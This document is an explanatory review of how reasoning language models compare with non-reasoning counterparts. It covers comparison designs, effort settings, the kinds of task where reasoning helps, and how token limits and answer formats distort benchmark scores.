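# When extra reasoning fails to help: reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning counterparts

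## What is compared when a reasoning model is set against a non-reasoning one?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of working before its final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in 2024, and most leading AI systems now work this way. The extra working raises accuracy on mathematics, programming and many other hard tasks, often by a large margin. It makes no difference on some tasks, and on a few the reasoning model scores lower than a similar model that answers straight away. Studies of these failures have multiplied since 2025, but their results are hard to combine, partly because "a similar model" can mean at least four different things.

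### How a model comes to write out its working

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token.

A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each new token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, count about 3.6 billion multiply-and-add operations per token for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, when 16,000 tokens precede the new one. At that rate, the model performs about 3.6 trillion operations if it writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before its answer. Researchers call the computation a model uses while answering test-time compute,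 and the usual way to increase it is to have the model write more tokens.

Developers build these models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training on example questions and good answers, usually followed by some reinforcement learning (training that rewards better outputs), turns the base model into an instruct model, the kind used in ordinary chatbots. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

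Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reach the right answer. In a well-known example from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When it answered immediately, it gave 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with a worked solution, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so it could use the written result of the subtraction when it did the addition.

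A reasoning model writes such steps without a worked example in the prompt. It also writes much more, producing hundreds or thousands of tokens in which it may try a method, check the result and start again. This text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, though companies that sell models mostly call it "thinking".

Developers usually produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's version. Training started from the V3 base model. The training program sampled 16 responses to each question and checked them automatically, comparing mathematical answers with the known result and running code against test cases. It also rewarded responses for putting their working between the right markers. Each response's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided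 by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, and the only reward counted is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right response scores about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

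The reward placed no conditions on the content of the working. Even so, responses grew steadily longer during training, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was strong at mathematics, but its traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To produce the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples of working and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), some of which contained no reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

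The term "base model" regularly causes confusion. Strictly, it means a model that has had only pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* follows this usage, with V3-Base as the base model and V3 as the "instructed" one. Other writers use the term loosely for whatever ordinary model is compared with a reasoning model. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) seem to do both in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. When they discuss pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, the base model is the one from which reinforcement learning began. When they contrast the structure of reasoning traces with the output of "base models", the term appears to include ordinary chat models too. The distinction matters because comparing R1 with V3-Base measures everything that post-training added, including the ability to follow a request at all, while comparing R1 with V3 measures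 the difference between two kinds of post-training.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Example | Held fixed | Varies along with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained siblings | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Pretraining, architecture, size | Post-training data and methods, output length, often sampling settings |
| Same weights, reasoning on or off | Qwen3-32B in its two modes | Weights; also sampling settings, if the evaluator matches them | Output length, a few tokens of the prompt |
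| Same weights, low or high effort | GPT-6.2 Astra at "low" and "high" | Weights | Output length; for agents, also the number of actions and checks |
| Ordinary model, with or without a request for steps | PaLM 540B in 2022 | Weights, sampling settings | The prompt, output length |

Comparing **siblings** matters to someone choosing between two finished products, but it is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because so much else in the training differs. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, and both reason at length. DeepSeek reports nearly equal scores for them on AIME 2024, at 77.9% and 79.8%. But on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, R1-Zero scores 46.6% and R1 scores 83.3%. Since both models reason, that gap of almost 37 points must come from the rest of the training. An evaluator who had tested only R1-Zero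 against an instruct model could easily have concluded that reasoning ruins instruction following.

Studies that compare sibling models often leave other differences uncontrolled as well. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares the Think and Instruct versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both versions come from the same base model, but the instruct version ran at temperature 0 and the reasoning version at its default settings. The study also presents a pair of Qwen3 models as a controlled comparison, but their printed names give 80 billion parameters for one and 30 billion for the other, so they cannot share a base model unless one name is a misprint. Comparisons between models that are not siblings are even less controlled. Althoubi (2026) points out in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency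 Never Notices* that such models differ in training data, post-training, tokenizer and size all at once.

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 is the standard example in research. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without written reasoning. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking is off, the software inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it.

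Comparing two modes of the same model allows a much better controlled experiment. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes on 1,171 problems, eight times each, with the same prompt, temperature, token limit and grader. A difference between the modes then comes from generating the reasoning trace or from a direct result of it, such as the longer output.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measured a quality of tone that it calls "warm restraint", and found that reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than separately trained chat models. The same study then switched reasoning on and off within 11 models. With reasoning on, three scored significantly better and none significantly worse; the pooled effect was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57.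 Turning reasoning on did not reproduce the large deficit, which was due to the particular models and their training.

That does not show that reasoning training is harmless, though. Qwen3 with its trace switched off has still been trained to reason. If that training damaged some other ability, both modes would be affected, and comparing them would not reveal the damage. The off mode may also give worse direct answers than a model built only for direct answers, in which case the comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning. Comparing the off mode with an instruct model trained from the same base model would better show the effect of the training.

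The thinking-off condition also needs checking. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that take images, video and sound, compared official thinking-off settings with an empty thought inserted into the thinking prompt. For the Qwen3.5 models, the two prompts are identical. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, they differ by a line or a flag, and these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with the empty thought. That difference is as large as many effects reported for reasoning itself, even though neither condition involved any reasoning. Althoubi cites an earlier attempt to turn thinking off that failed because the company hosting the model accepted the instruction but ignored it.

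Many models have an **effort setting**, such as low or high, for how much they should reason. Comparing settings can show whether more reasoning helps a model that already reasons, but not how it would perform without reasoning. The setting can also change more than reasoning. In Anthropic's coding agent, it affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before consulting the user, according to the company's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. A better score at high effort may therefore come more from reading extra files than from extra reasoning.

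A related design caps the number of tokens in the trace, and the choice of cap can decide the result. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between agents, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The capped run therefore showed only about a quarter of the benefit. Cutting a trace short also differs from asking the model for a short one. In *S1Arena-MM*, the experimenters did not tell the model its budget; they cut its text at fixed points and read off the answer it favoured at each. Qwen3 can answer from a trace cut short in this way, but its developers report that they never trained it to.

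The oldest design prompts an ordinary model to show its steps. The evaluator can hold the weights and sampling constant and vary the written text to find out which part of it matters. Wei and colleagues did this and found that having the model print a row of dots before its answer, to add computation without content, worked about as well as answering directly, as did having it explain itself after the answer. The benefit came from steps written in words before the answer. It was absent in small models, whose chains were fluent but illogical, and tiny or negative on problems needing a single step.

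These results come from models that were not trained to reason at length, so they are a poor guide to models that were. The design can also mislead if the model writes out its working whether or not the prompt requests it, because both conditions then contain reasoning and the difference between them shrinks.

### From a prompt to an effort setting

*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scratchpads", a forerunner of prompting for steps that let models record intermediate results, mainly when working with programs. Wei and colleagues followed in January 2022 with prompts that included worked examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that researchers found later that year that the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough without examples. With o1 in 2024 and R1 in January 2025, developers trained the behaviour into the models, so users could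 no longer remove it by rewording a question.

Settings gave users back control over a model's reasoning. Qwen3 offered its toggle in 2025. Google let users of Gemini 2.5 set a maximum number of thinking tokens. In November 2025, Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) announced in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* that named levels replaced this limit in Gemini 3. OpenAI's early reasoning models had effort levels, but users couldn't turn reasoning off. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 was the first to accept "none", and used it by default.

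The most capable models have again lost the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI now rejects the setting "none" for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although it still accepts it for GPT-5.6. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* (as of November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 cannot run without thinking. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can, except at the two highest effort levels, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes only the thinking before its reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 4. Some open-weights models also lack an off setting. Tinfoil, a company that hosts models, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason. The cleanest of the four comparisons, which runs the same weights with reasoning on and off, is therefore no longer available for the strongest models, and same-weights evidence comes from older or smaller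 ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) already used Gemini 3 Flash instead of the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro because only Flash offered a "minimal" level, which still allows a little reasoning.

Current models also adjust how much they reason. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may skip the trace on a simple question at any effort level, and that a sentence in the prompt can make it think more or less often. An experiment labelled "reasoning on" may therefore include many answers produced without reasoning. The evaluator can count the thinking tokens, which Anthropic and OpenAI both report, but cannot read the trace itself, because Anthropic returns at most a summary and OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens.

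The labels on settings can also mislead. In mid-2026, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* showed that a request for low effort from its V4 Pro model ran at high effort, so anyone comparing the two would have tested the same condition twice. The same page states that in thinking mode the model ignores any temperature the user sets and returns no error, so an evaluator who sets temperature 0 for both modes would get it in at most one. The reasoning trace also counts towards token limits, so a reasoning model can use up its whole allowance before it writes any answer.

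## How often does reasoning help, and on which tasks does the gain disappear?

Reasoning raises accuracy in most published comparisons. The gain is large on mathematics and other problems that a model can solve in definite steps, and often small elsewhere. Researchers noticed this pattern before anyone released a reasoning model, when they usually got written steps by asking an ordinary model for them.

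### Gains by type of task

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered the early evidence on chain of thought (CoT), a common name for written steps. The team searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a prompt for steps with a prompt for an immediate answer, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain from writing steps was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

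Researchers tend to publish methods that worked, so a survey of papers may overstate the benefit. Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, while questions about common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response.

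They also split the work into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, which means solving them. Written steps helped mainly with execution, but handing the model's equations to a conventional solver program worked better than having the model solve them.

Training a model to reason seems to help more widely than prompting did. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer each training question twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They then used distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, to produce pairs of students from Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One student in each pair learned from the plain answers and the other from the reasoning traces and answers. Both students had the same base model, teacher and questions,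 which avoids most of the differences that confuse comparisons between commercial reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts.

The table shows how many points the reasoning student gained over its twin after training on 1.3 million general examples.

| Type of task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
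| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

Reasoning students did better in 18 of the 20 cases. The gains on general open-ended tasks are surprising because two of the three tests in that group are reading comprehension, where Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training text. Both students saw the same number of examples, but the reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the plain answers.

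The result depended heavily on the training data. When Boizard and colleagues trained new pairs on 300,000 mathematics examples, the reasoning students won only 10 of 20 cases. They still gained on mathematics from 1.5 billion parameters up, but did worse on general open-ended tasks at every size. The smallest scored 8.2% on these tasks, compared with 31.8% for its non-reasoning twin; at 14 billion parameters the gap was 1.6 points. The twins had trained on the same problems without a similar loss of general ability, so the damage came from learning mathematics through long traces.

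Reasoning students also need much more compute to run, because their outputs are 7 to 15 times as long as those of their instruct counterparts. Boizard and colleagues found that using the same compute on a larger instruct model was usually at least as good. On general multiple-choice tests, an instruct student with 7 billion parameters performed about as well as a reasoning student with 3 billion, with a fifth of the training compute. At equal compute, reasoning students matched instruct students only on open-ended tasks, and mostly from 7 billion parameters up. Training on plain answers first, then on reasoning traces for the last quarter to half of the examples, took less compute and kept most of the accuracy gain.

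### Switching reasoning on in recent models

Distilled students are small, and the strongest models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Larger models also mostly improve in tests that switch reasoning on and off. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort 1,500 alerts from a telescope survey into five equally common classes, such as supernova, asteroid or false alarm. Each alert came with three small images and a list of measurements. With reasoning on, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 60.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 35.0% to 44.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 43.7% to 51.1% for GPT-5.4.

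The smaller Qwen models had different results. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-35B gained about one point, and Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.3% to 8.4%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the 4B model's low score suggests that answers were missing. The printed standard errors support this. For the intermediate scores, they fit a sample of only about 320 alerts for the 4B model with reasoning on, compared with about 1,360 with it off. If the other alerts had no usable answer and counted as wrong, the model was right on about 40% of the alerts it answered with reasoning, compared with about 25% without it. The same calculation suggests that the 35B model left about a third of its alerts unanswered when reasoning. Both models may have answered the easier alerts, so these figures do not prove that reasoning helped, but they make it unlikely that it made the 4B model worse at recognising supernovae.

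*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tests simple operations on characters, such as deciding whether a string reads the same backwards. On that task, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% with no examples in the prompt, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one example and from 95.2% to 88.6% with four. Every response was readable, so missing answers cannot explain the losses. In the four-example test, the model recognised only 77% of the palindromes with reasoning on, compared with 91% with it off, and made almost no mistakes on the other strings in either mode.

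Larni and colleagues suggest that the reasoning traces interfere with a task the model can already do, but they did not test this explanation. Their use of temperature 0 in both modes may have contributed. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, notes that developers usually recommend 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly because lower temperatures can cause repetitive loops. The other model that Larni and colleagues ran in both modes, Gemma 4 31B, scored about the same in each on four tasks where it was already near the maximum.

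Whether reasoning appears to help can also depend on the measure. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gave three open-weights models the past survey answers of 500 people in Germany and asked them to predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. Reasoning did not change accuracy, defined as how close a prediction came to the real answer on the question's scale. But it improved the correlation between predicted and real answers across people, so the models got better at predicting who would score higher than others.

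Closeness may not be a sensitive enough measure to show much improvement. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier study, on American data, in which a simulated respondent scored 0.748 when the model had a full description of the person and 0.734 when it had none. If a full description raises the score by only 0.014, better reasoning about the person could easily leave it unchanged.

### Difficulty and room for improvement

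A model that already gets nearly every question right has little to gain from reasoning. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy questions and hard problems. One easy question asks for the length in centimetres of a steel rod one metre long. Most of the easy questions were included only if another model answered them correctly in all eight attempts. The hard problems are competition mathematics and puzzles involving games, graphs and logic. Four of the models tested both with and without reasoning scored as follows, in per cent.

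| Model | Easy, reasoning off | Easy, reasoning on | Hard, reasoning off | Hard, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

All four models in the table became slightly more accurate on easy questions with reasoning on, although Aggarwal and colleagues write that reasoning models often overthink simple queries "without improving performance". The models' overthinking consisted of using extra tokens, with Qwen3-8B averaging 1,588 reasoning tokens per easy question. The study's main score for the easy set counts a correct answer only if the model stayed under a limit on reasoning tokens, and averages the result over limits up to 1,000. Turning reasoning on lowers Qwen3-8B's score from 95.8 to 16.3, even though the model answers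 more questions correctly.

The gains on the hard set are larger than a typical user should expect, because Aggarwal and colleagues selected tasks on which reasoning helps a lot. Out of 100 types of puzzle, they kept only the 11 on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 points, even though the second model is more than 100 times larger. Even with reasoning off, the Qwen3 models in the table wrote about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per hard problem, so the table compares short working with long working.

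Difficulty can also work against reasoning when a problem requires a long chain of steps. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if–then". Models had to judge whether each statement was true. The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families either to write a proof before giving a verdict or to give the verdict at once. Both versions trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements that needed longer proofs.

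The study describes each group of statements by its breadth (how many different statements of a given size it contains) and its depth (how many steps a proof takes). Proof-writing models usually did better on broad, shallow groups, especially when the models were large. Direct models did better on narrow groups, even when the task was only to check whether a proposition appeared in a list. The deepest group used versions of the pigeonhole principle, the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. These statements resemble one another, but their proofs can be exponentially long. On this group, a direct model with 7 billion parameters beat its proof-writing counterpart by as much as 50 points.

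The proof-writing models generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, and many of their failures on deep problems were proofs that never reached a verdict. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, adds the theoretical explanation that long traces dilute the information the model needs to answer correctly. The direct models may have learned a shortcut that worked for the whole narrow family of problems, though the experiment does not establish this.

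These models learned to copy the steps of a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. Reinforcement learning might have taught them a shorter procedure, and Tong and colleagues warn that their setup does not fully represent systems trained that way. The result still shows that written reasoning can be poorly suited to a task even when the task consists entirely of explicit steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also reported that the benefit disappears on both very easy and very hard puzzles, although critics dispute how much of that was due to token limits.

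Models tend to write longer traces on harder items, but trace length is a poor guide to how much reasoning helps. Arthur had 120 people and seven reasoning models choose the better explanation for events in short stories. All seven models wrote more on the items that took people longer, even after he corrected for the length of the text. Yet Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant relation, across subjects, between how much models wrote and how much reasoning improved their scores. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens. In experiments by Boizard and colleagues, the traces before wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those before right answers.

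### Steps that a model can check

Longer reasoning should help most when a model can notice a mistake and fix it. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, using 15 open-weights models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to mark reasoning errors in 15,282 responses. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of the responses that contained a reasoning error, compared with 17.8% for instruct models.

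The reasoning models were more accurate on four of the six benchmarks. On LogiQA2, which asks about the logic of arguments in short passages, the instruct models scored 58.4% and the reasoning models 54.1%. The instruct models also recovered from errors more often, in 24.5% of cases compared with 11.1%. Nyandwi and colleagues say this is because quickly recognizing an argument's form helps on LogiQA2, and note that the instruct models skipped steps more often and still answered correctly.

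The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The comparison was between related models with different training, not the same weights in two modes. Some of the instruct models probably wrote out steps too, because the evaluation used a benchmark's own step-by-step prompt where one existed. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer before it marked the errors, which could have made it more likely to find errors in responses with wrong final answers. The LogiQA2 result does show that reasoning doesn't always help on tasks labelled "logic". A model can derive and check the answer to a formal puzzle, whereas a question about an argument in prose may depend mostly on reading the passage correctly.

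Reasoning also adds little when a model lacks information. In *BALAR* (2026), models worked inside a system that asks questions before it settles on an answer. Replacing an instruct model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved scores on two deductive tasks by a relative 10.9% and 36.5%, but did not change performance on a clinical task. *BALAR* attributes this to diagnosis depending more on gathering the right facts than on thinking longer about them. Factual recall may be a similar case, and some visual tasks are hard to put into written steps.

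Reasoning can also help on tasks without checkable steps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 predicted the success of research ideas about 5 points more accurately with reasoning on. GPT-5 also improved as its reasoning effort increased, though each increase helped less. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1, a non-reasoning model, to reason, its score fell from 30.0% to 27.4% on the main test but rose from 12.8% to 36.3% on another, so the effect of prompting is unclear. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), 19 reasoning models solved about 19% of 201 Japanese riddles, and 16 non-reasoning models solved about 9%. Riddles depend more on sudden insight than on following a procedure. But the two groups were not matched, and newer models generally did better, so reasoning may account for only part of the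 difference.

Reasoning can also raise a model's average score without fixing a particular weakness. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading detail. Reasoning models were more accurate overall, but the misleading detail hurt their performance about as much as it hurt that of the other models.

### Answer format and model strength

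Two of the studies seem to disagree about how much answer format matters. Boizard and colleagues call it the main predictor of whether reasoning is worthwhile, and report that reasoning helps on open-ended tasks but not on multiple-choice ones. Sprague and colleagues concluded that format matters little, after finding no overall gain on one set of short-answer questions and only a mild one on a set of free-form responses.

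Much of the conflict disappears when accuracy and output length are considered separately. In Boizard and colleagues' results, student models with 14 billion parameters gained 8.1 points on general tasks in both the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. At 7 billion, the gains on mathematics were 21.3 points for open-ended questions and 21.8 for multiple choice. Format made a clear difference to accuracy mainly for small models on general questions. It made a bigger difference to output length, which reasoning increased to about 7 times as long on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as long on multiple choice. Even this difference may not be due to format alone, because Boizard and colleagues used a different benchmark for each format within law, code and physics. Summarizing a program, for example, differs from answering an exam question about code in more than the format of the answer.

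Results also differ on whether stronger models gain more from reasoning. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, the gain on open-ended mathematics grew from 4.7 points in the smallest student to 21.1 in the largest. Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about pictures, the reasoning version's advantage shrank from 18.3 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.7 at 32 billion.

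In Aggarwal and colleagues' results, the gain from reasoning on easy questions falls as Qwen3 gets larger, from 4.8 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 2.2 at 8 billion and 1.4 at 235 billion. On hard problems it rises, from 22.3 to 33.7 to 36.6. The last figure is probably too high because the selection favoured puzzles on which Qwen3-235B did badly without reasoning, but this does not directly explain the rise from 1.7 to 8 billion. Reasoning helps weak models less on hard problems because they often cannot complete a long solution, while strong models have little left to gain on easy questions they already answer correctly. Larger models may therefore gain more from reasoning than smaller ones on a benchmark that is hard today, but less a year later, when they have nearly mastered it.

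## How many reported deficits come from token limits and answer formats?

Token limits cause some of the largest deficits reported for reasoning models. When a reasoning model uses all its tokens on the reasoning trace, it never gives an answer, and the grader marks the question wrong. The non-reasoning counterpart answers in a few hundred tokens or fewer and rarely comes near the limit. The resulting gap matters to anyone who has to work under that limit, but it is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model's answers worse. Question format can also distort a comparison, though neither problem explains every reported deficit.

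### What a cut-off trace does to a score

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They ran the model at temperature 0 with thinking on and off, under the same token limits. With a limit of 512 tokens, it solved 93.1% of the problems with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. With a limit of 256, it solved 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. The direct answers averaged about 150 tokens, while only 37.4% of the thinking traces finished within 512.

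To find out where the loss came from, Nie and colleagues split the thinking score into two parts:

accuracy = (share of traces that finish × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

When a trace finished within 512 tokens, the answer was right 99.0% of the time. When the limit cut a trace off, the grading program searched the unfinished text for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number. That gave the right answer 31.8% of the time. The calculation is therefore:

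0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.370 + 0.199 = 0.569

The total has to match the observed 56.9%, because the formula only sorts the same answers into two groups, but the split helps locate the errors. The model got 43.1% of the problems wrong, and traces that finished account for only 0.4 percentage points of that.

The model might not have scored 99% without a token limit, because the problems whose traces finished early were probably easier than the rest. But the limit still made the test far from fair. Only 37% of traces finished, whereas thinking would have needed (0.931 − 0.318) / (0.990 − 0.318), or about 91%, to finish in order to match direct answers, if the accuracies stayed the same.

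The newer Qwen3.5-27B did worse. At 512 tokens, it scored 95.5% with thinking off and 18.4% with thinking on, because only 0.7% of its traces finished. Nie and colleagues conclude that the penalty grows with model size. However, their 8-billion-parameter model is from the Qwen3 generation, while the two larger ones are from Qwen3.5. The 9-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the 27-billion one, at 15.5%, so the longer traces may be due to the newer generation rather than size.

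The unfinished traces still contained useful work. Nie and colleagues gave them to the same model with thinking off and a separate token limit for the answer. On competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 that the model had not settled in a first attempt without thinking, accuracy was 25.4 percentage points higher than when the trace and the answer shared one limit.

### Where the two modes cross

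As the limit rises, more traces finish and thinking catches up. The table shows where this happened in the experiments by Nie and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Limit at which thinking catches up |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | About 2,048 tokens |
| Five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | Qwen3-8B | Between 1,024 and 2,048 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | Above 2,048 (54.8% with thinking, 68.4% without) |
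| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-27B | Above 4,096 (87.5% with thinking, 98.0% without) |

Harder problems generally need longer traces, so they also raise the token limit above which reasoning models outperform their non-reasoning counterparts. A fixed limit therefore tends to penalise reasoning most on the problems where it would otherwise help most. An evaluator who picks 2,048 tokens because it is enough for GSM8K will get a misleading result on MATH-500.

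Nie and colleagues argue that equal token limits are the right test for someone who pays per token and must choose a mode in advance. That is a reasonable way to compare costs. Even where the two modes reached the same accuracy on GSM8K, thinking used 744 tokens per problem and direct answering used 153. But a study meant to measure ability needs a limit high enough for nearly all traces to finish.

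Which model looks best can also depend on the token limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models at seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B are instruct models, while GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B reason before they answer. The table shows the best-scoring model at four of the limits. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

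| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

At 512 tokens, the smallest model scored highest on the hardest test because it reached an answer more often, but its score was still below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. GPT-OSS's leads on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond at 4,096 tokens are too small to be statistically significant.

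Even 4,096 tokens were too few for Qwen3-32B, which reached the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore also compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. On MATH-500, this moved Qwen3-32B into first place, with 86.7%. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS still beat it by 85.9% to 64.8%, though on only 71 questions. Truncation had lowered Qwen's ranking in mathematics, but it does not explain why Qwen trailed in science. Some finished responses also went from right to wrong as the limit rose, a problem separate from truncation.

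Tight token limits still produce surprising results for the newest models. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly. It averaged 62.7% on four sets of mathematics problems, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.4%. However, the small model had a limit of 8,192 tokens, while the large ones had roughly 2,000. Zeng and colleagues describe the budgets as matched because the two models used similar numbers of tokens on average (1,476 and 1,586). On the AIME 2025 competition, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 2,048 tokens and solved none of the problems, which suggests that practically every response reached the limit. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens there and solved 10%. The experiment shows that the training made a small model concise, but not that it became better at mathematics than Gemini.

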